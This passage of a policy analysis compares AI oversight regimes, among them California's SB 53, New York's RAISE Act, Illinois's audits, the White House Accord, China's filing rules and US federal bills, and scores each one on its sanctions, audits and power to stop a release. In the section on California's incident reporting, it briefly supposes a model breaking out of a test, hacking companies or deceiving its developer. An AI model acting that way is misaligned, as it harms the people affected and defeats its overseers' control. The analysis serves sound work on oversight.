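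The sanctions are the weakest part. *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2026) caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every 18 hours. To take away the $167 million gain in the earlier example of skipped safety tests, the state would have to prove 167 separate violations. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

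The clause gives nobody the power to stop a release, so that score is 0. A court might still order a developer to stop under California's general law on unfair business practices, but SB 53 itself provides only for financial penalties.

The same committee analysis notes that legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke out of a test and hacked several companies without hurting anyone, the incident would probably not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, which earns a 2 for monitoring. But the definition leaves out most near misses, so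 the state will not receive the most common warnings.

California's law may reach further than the EU's in one respect. It requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are confidential, and the state can't order a developer to act on them, but officials learn something about models the public has never seen.

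New York's law, the RAISE Act, is somewhat stricter. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office that can add reporting requirements (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its scores are the same as California's because the anchors don't distinguish between reporting deadlines, and because the office hasn't yet written any rules. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

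Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But the developer hires the auditor, so this is second-party review and scores 2. The audit requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. How much the auditors will see remains uncertain, so access scores 1–3.

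The Illinois auditors will check whether developers follow their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass, while one that promised more and fell slightly short would fail. California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive to promise less, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law but may weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

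### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment during training and use.
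- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the first board review. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

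The companies hire their own auditors, so independence scores 2, higher than in California. Timing scores 1–2 because an auditor without a deadline may report after the model's release. Access scores 0–3 because the accord as reported doesn't specify what the auditors may see. Burden of proof and both kinds of sanction score 0. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Monitoring scores 1, for voluntary internal reporting.

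A separate executive order from June 2026 may matter more. The order gives the government up to 30 days with certain models before the developer shares them with other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials could learn a great deal in that time. But the administration hadn't published its framework for these reviews by September, when a coalition asked for it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who tests what, or what happens if a model does badly, so the order isn't scored in the scorecard.

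### China's filing and security assessment

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing for public services that can influence public opinion. Officials treat the filing much like an approval. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models with batches of questions. An employee of one company said the company failed the first time for unclear reasons and took months to pass. Timing therefore scores 2 on the wording of the rules and 3 in practice.

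A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, most of them about political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. The developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 per cent of sampled answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer.

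Under the standard, developers should pay attention to biological weapons and to models that copy themselves, but its pass marks cover only content risks. A model can answer one forbidden question in 20 and still pass, which would be far too lenient for questions about weapons. China's burden of proof therefore scores 3 for the listed content risks but only 1 for catastrophic risks.

Officials do their own testing (3) and can make a company explain its training data and algorithms (2–3). They can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. They publish few details of how they use this power, so the scores are 2–4 for the cost of a violation and 3–4 for the power to stop. Companies must report illegal content and serious security incidents, so the score for monitoring is 2.

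The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, not to internal research. They are also poorly suited to models whose weights anyone can download, and many Chinese developers release their best models this way.

### The completed scorecard

| Regime | Timing | Burden of proof | Independence | Access | Cost of a violation | Power to stop | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
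| FDA Class III | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2–4 | 4 | 2 |
| EU AI Act | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1–2 | 2 | 2 |
| China | 2–3 | 1–3 | 3 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 | 2 |
| California | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| New York, from 2027 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Illinois, with audits from 2028 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| White House Accord | 1–2 | 0 | 2 | 0–3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next table weights the six features equally and uses the lower of the two scores for sanctions. Under the non-compensatory rule, the overall score is the lowest feature score, so high scores on other features cannot offset it.

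| Regime | Average | Lowest score | Weakest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Class III | 3.17–3.50 | 2 | Monitoring |
| EU AI Act | 2.17–2.33 | 1–2 | Sanctions |
| China | 2.00–3.00 | 1–2 | Burden of proof for catastrophic risks |
| Illinois | 1.33–1.67 | 0 | Power to stop |
| California | 1.17 | 0 | Power to stop |
| New York | 1.17 | 0 | Power to stop |
| White House Accord | 0.67–1.33 | 0 | Sanctions and burden of proof |

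Under both rules, the EU and China rank above the three states and the accord, but not above the FDA. Treating timing and burden of proof as a single feature doesn't change this. The EU's and China's ranges overlap, and neither rule ranks one above the other. On catastrophic risks alone, China belongs towards the lower end of its range.

The order among the American regimes is much less secure. Illinois has a higher average than California because of its audits, but both score 0 under the non-compensatory rule. California's average also falls within the accord's range, even though its law has penalties, because the accord promises outside auditors and California doesn't require them.

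A minimum score of 2 for sanctions would reject all three states and the accord. The FDA and China would pass. The EU would pass only if the Commission proved willing to take a model off the market, since the fine alone is too small.

### Powers that officials have used

The EU's position depends heavily on powers it has barely begun to use. If the Commission only asked questions, developers or evaluators they choose would carry out the examinations, and the EU's independence score would fall from 3 to 1–2. Its access score would also fall to 1–2. Its average would then be between 1.50 and 2.00, close to Illinois's.

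The Commission has had these powers for four months and has used the mildest of them on the first known serious incidents. That record is too short to show whether the Commission is timid. A better test will be whether it examines a model itself before the developer replaces that model with a newer one.

China's regime, by contrast, is stricter in practice than on paper, because officials have turned a filing requirement into something close to a veto. It is also less predictable, because a company that is rejected without a clear reason can't know what to fix.

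California's law has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to score how the Attorney General uses it. The New York and Illinois laws have no track record. The accord's first deadline is 31 December, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept their commitments.

### Bills in Congress and a proposal in California

Congress hadn't passed any of the main federal proposals by early December, and their details may change. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published one of them, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million would face outside audits twice a year. For three years, the draft would also override state laws on how companies develop models, but not those on how people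 use them. Labour unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

In July the sponsors introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments among the bill's requirements, with heavier duties for larger developers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, one of the bill's supporters wanted to add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

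Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a potentially stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge those blocks in court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

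Anthropic has circulated its own AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording that overrides state laws.

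| Proposal | Timing | Burden of proof | Independence | Access | Cost of a violation | Power to stop | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 2–4 | 0–4 |
| FRONTIER Act | 2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 0–4 | 0–2 | 2 |
| Great American AI Act | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 0–4 | 0–2 | 1–2 |
| Anthropic's bill | 0–2 | 1–2 | 2 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 2 | 0–4 |

These ranges are too wide to rank the regimes. The Senate draft's average could fall anywhere from 0.67, the bottom of the accord's range, to 3.50, the top of the FDA's. The power to stop is the most informative column. Anthropic's bill scores 2 there because the government would have to prove danger first, and proving that a catastrophe is imminent is especially hard when nobody can measure the danger well. The Senate draft would score higher if officials could block a model on reasonable suspicion and the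 company had to go to court to overturn the decision.

The two House bills would improve on California and New York mainly by requiring audits. Their score for independence depends on who chooses the auditor. The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts the Great American AI Act's mandatory independent assessment with Europe's product rules, under which manufacturers declare their own compliance. This is a real difference, but the Act's auditors would be second-party examiners if developers could pick them. The EU also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include powers of examination that ordinary product declarations don't involve.

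Several of these proposals would replace state laws with a federal one. A weak federal law could stop Illinois's audits before they start and keep states from gaining stronger powers later. It would not take away any power to block models, because no state has one.

In November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, compulsory third-party oversight, a limit on AI that improves itself and an emergency power to shut down AI systems (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). If this became law, the $1 million penalty could become the weakest part of California's oversight. The combined score for sanctions would rise only from 0 to 1 unless the state also raised the penalty or could use the shutdown power to punish violations as well as handle emergencies.

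### What supporters of lighter regimes say the scores miss

Defenders of the state laws say that a scorecard based on strictness undervalues flexibility. *Regulating the Frontier* argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. An approval test written for this year's models might be useless for next year's, but the regime would still score 3 or 4 for timing. This criticism is fair, because the anchors cover when a review happens but not whether the test is any good.

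A second argument is that lighter rules produce the knowledge that stricter ones need. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes a dilemma like Collingridge's, in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, but requires them to disclose evidence and gives officials some means of checking it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise describes disclosure as a way to build the information that later policy will require.

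That argument fits the earlier finding that an approval requirement is of little use when the regulator doesn't know how many flaws the test catches. But the evidence has to be good enough to learn from, and California gets summaries, allows redactions and excludes most harmless near misses. Ziosi and her co-authors also want the state to receive more information about serious incidents and to strengthen independent evaluation. One of them has joined Anthropic and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI, both after finishing their work on the report.

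Disclosure can also change behaviour without a regulator. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to American securities law, which makes companies publish the facts and leaves investors to judge them. Published frameworks could help journalists, employees, large customers and plaintiffs' lawyers, whom the sanctions score leaves out. The comparison with securities law is weaker for catastrophes, because investors risk their own money, while most victims would not be the developer's customers.

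Scoring each regime separately also hides that the same developers face several at once. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard in all three states, which would give those laws national influence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider consensus forming around published safety frameworks. A developer that also sells in Europe must meet the EU's rules, which match or exceed California's on every feature in the table. For such a company, California mainly adds protection for whistleblowers and a rule on internal use, but it doesn't add a local official who can halt a dangerous release.

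Opponents of state regulation care more about costs, which are deliberately left out of the scores. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* argues that conflicting state rules cause confusion and compliance errors. It cites a count of 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, and quotes Daniel Didech, the lead House sponsor of the Illinois law, as saying "the states shouldn't be doing this". Most of those bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the three frontier laws share many definitions, so the number exaggerates the problem for frontier developers. Didech's point is stronger, since a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. But he was arguing for a federal law, which the country doesn't yet have.

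The White House makes a broader case for cooperation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Cooperation can begin sooner than a law, and companies may voluntarily show officials things they would otherwise fight in court to withhold. The accord went from signature to agreed deadlines in about two months, while the House bills were still waiting for a vote. It gets zeros for sanctions because, if an auditor reports in February that a company's controls don't work, the government has no power under the accord to make the company fix them.
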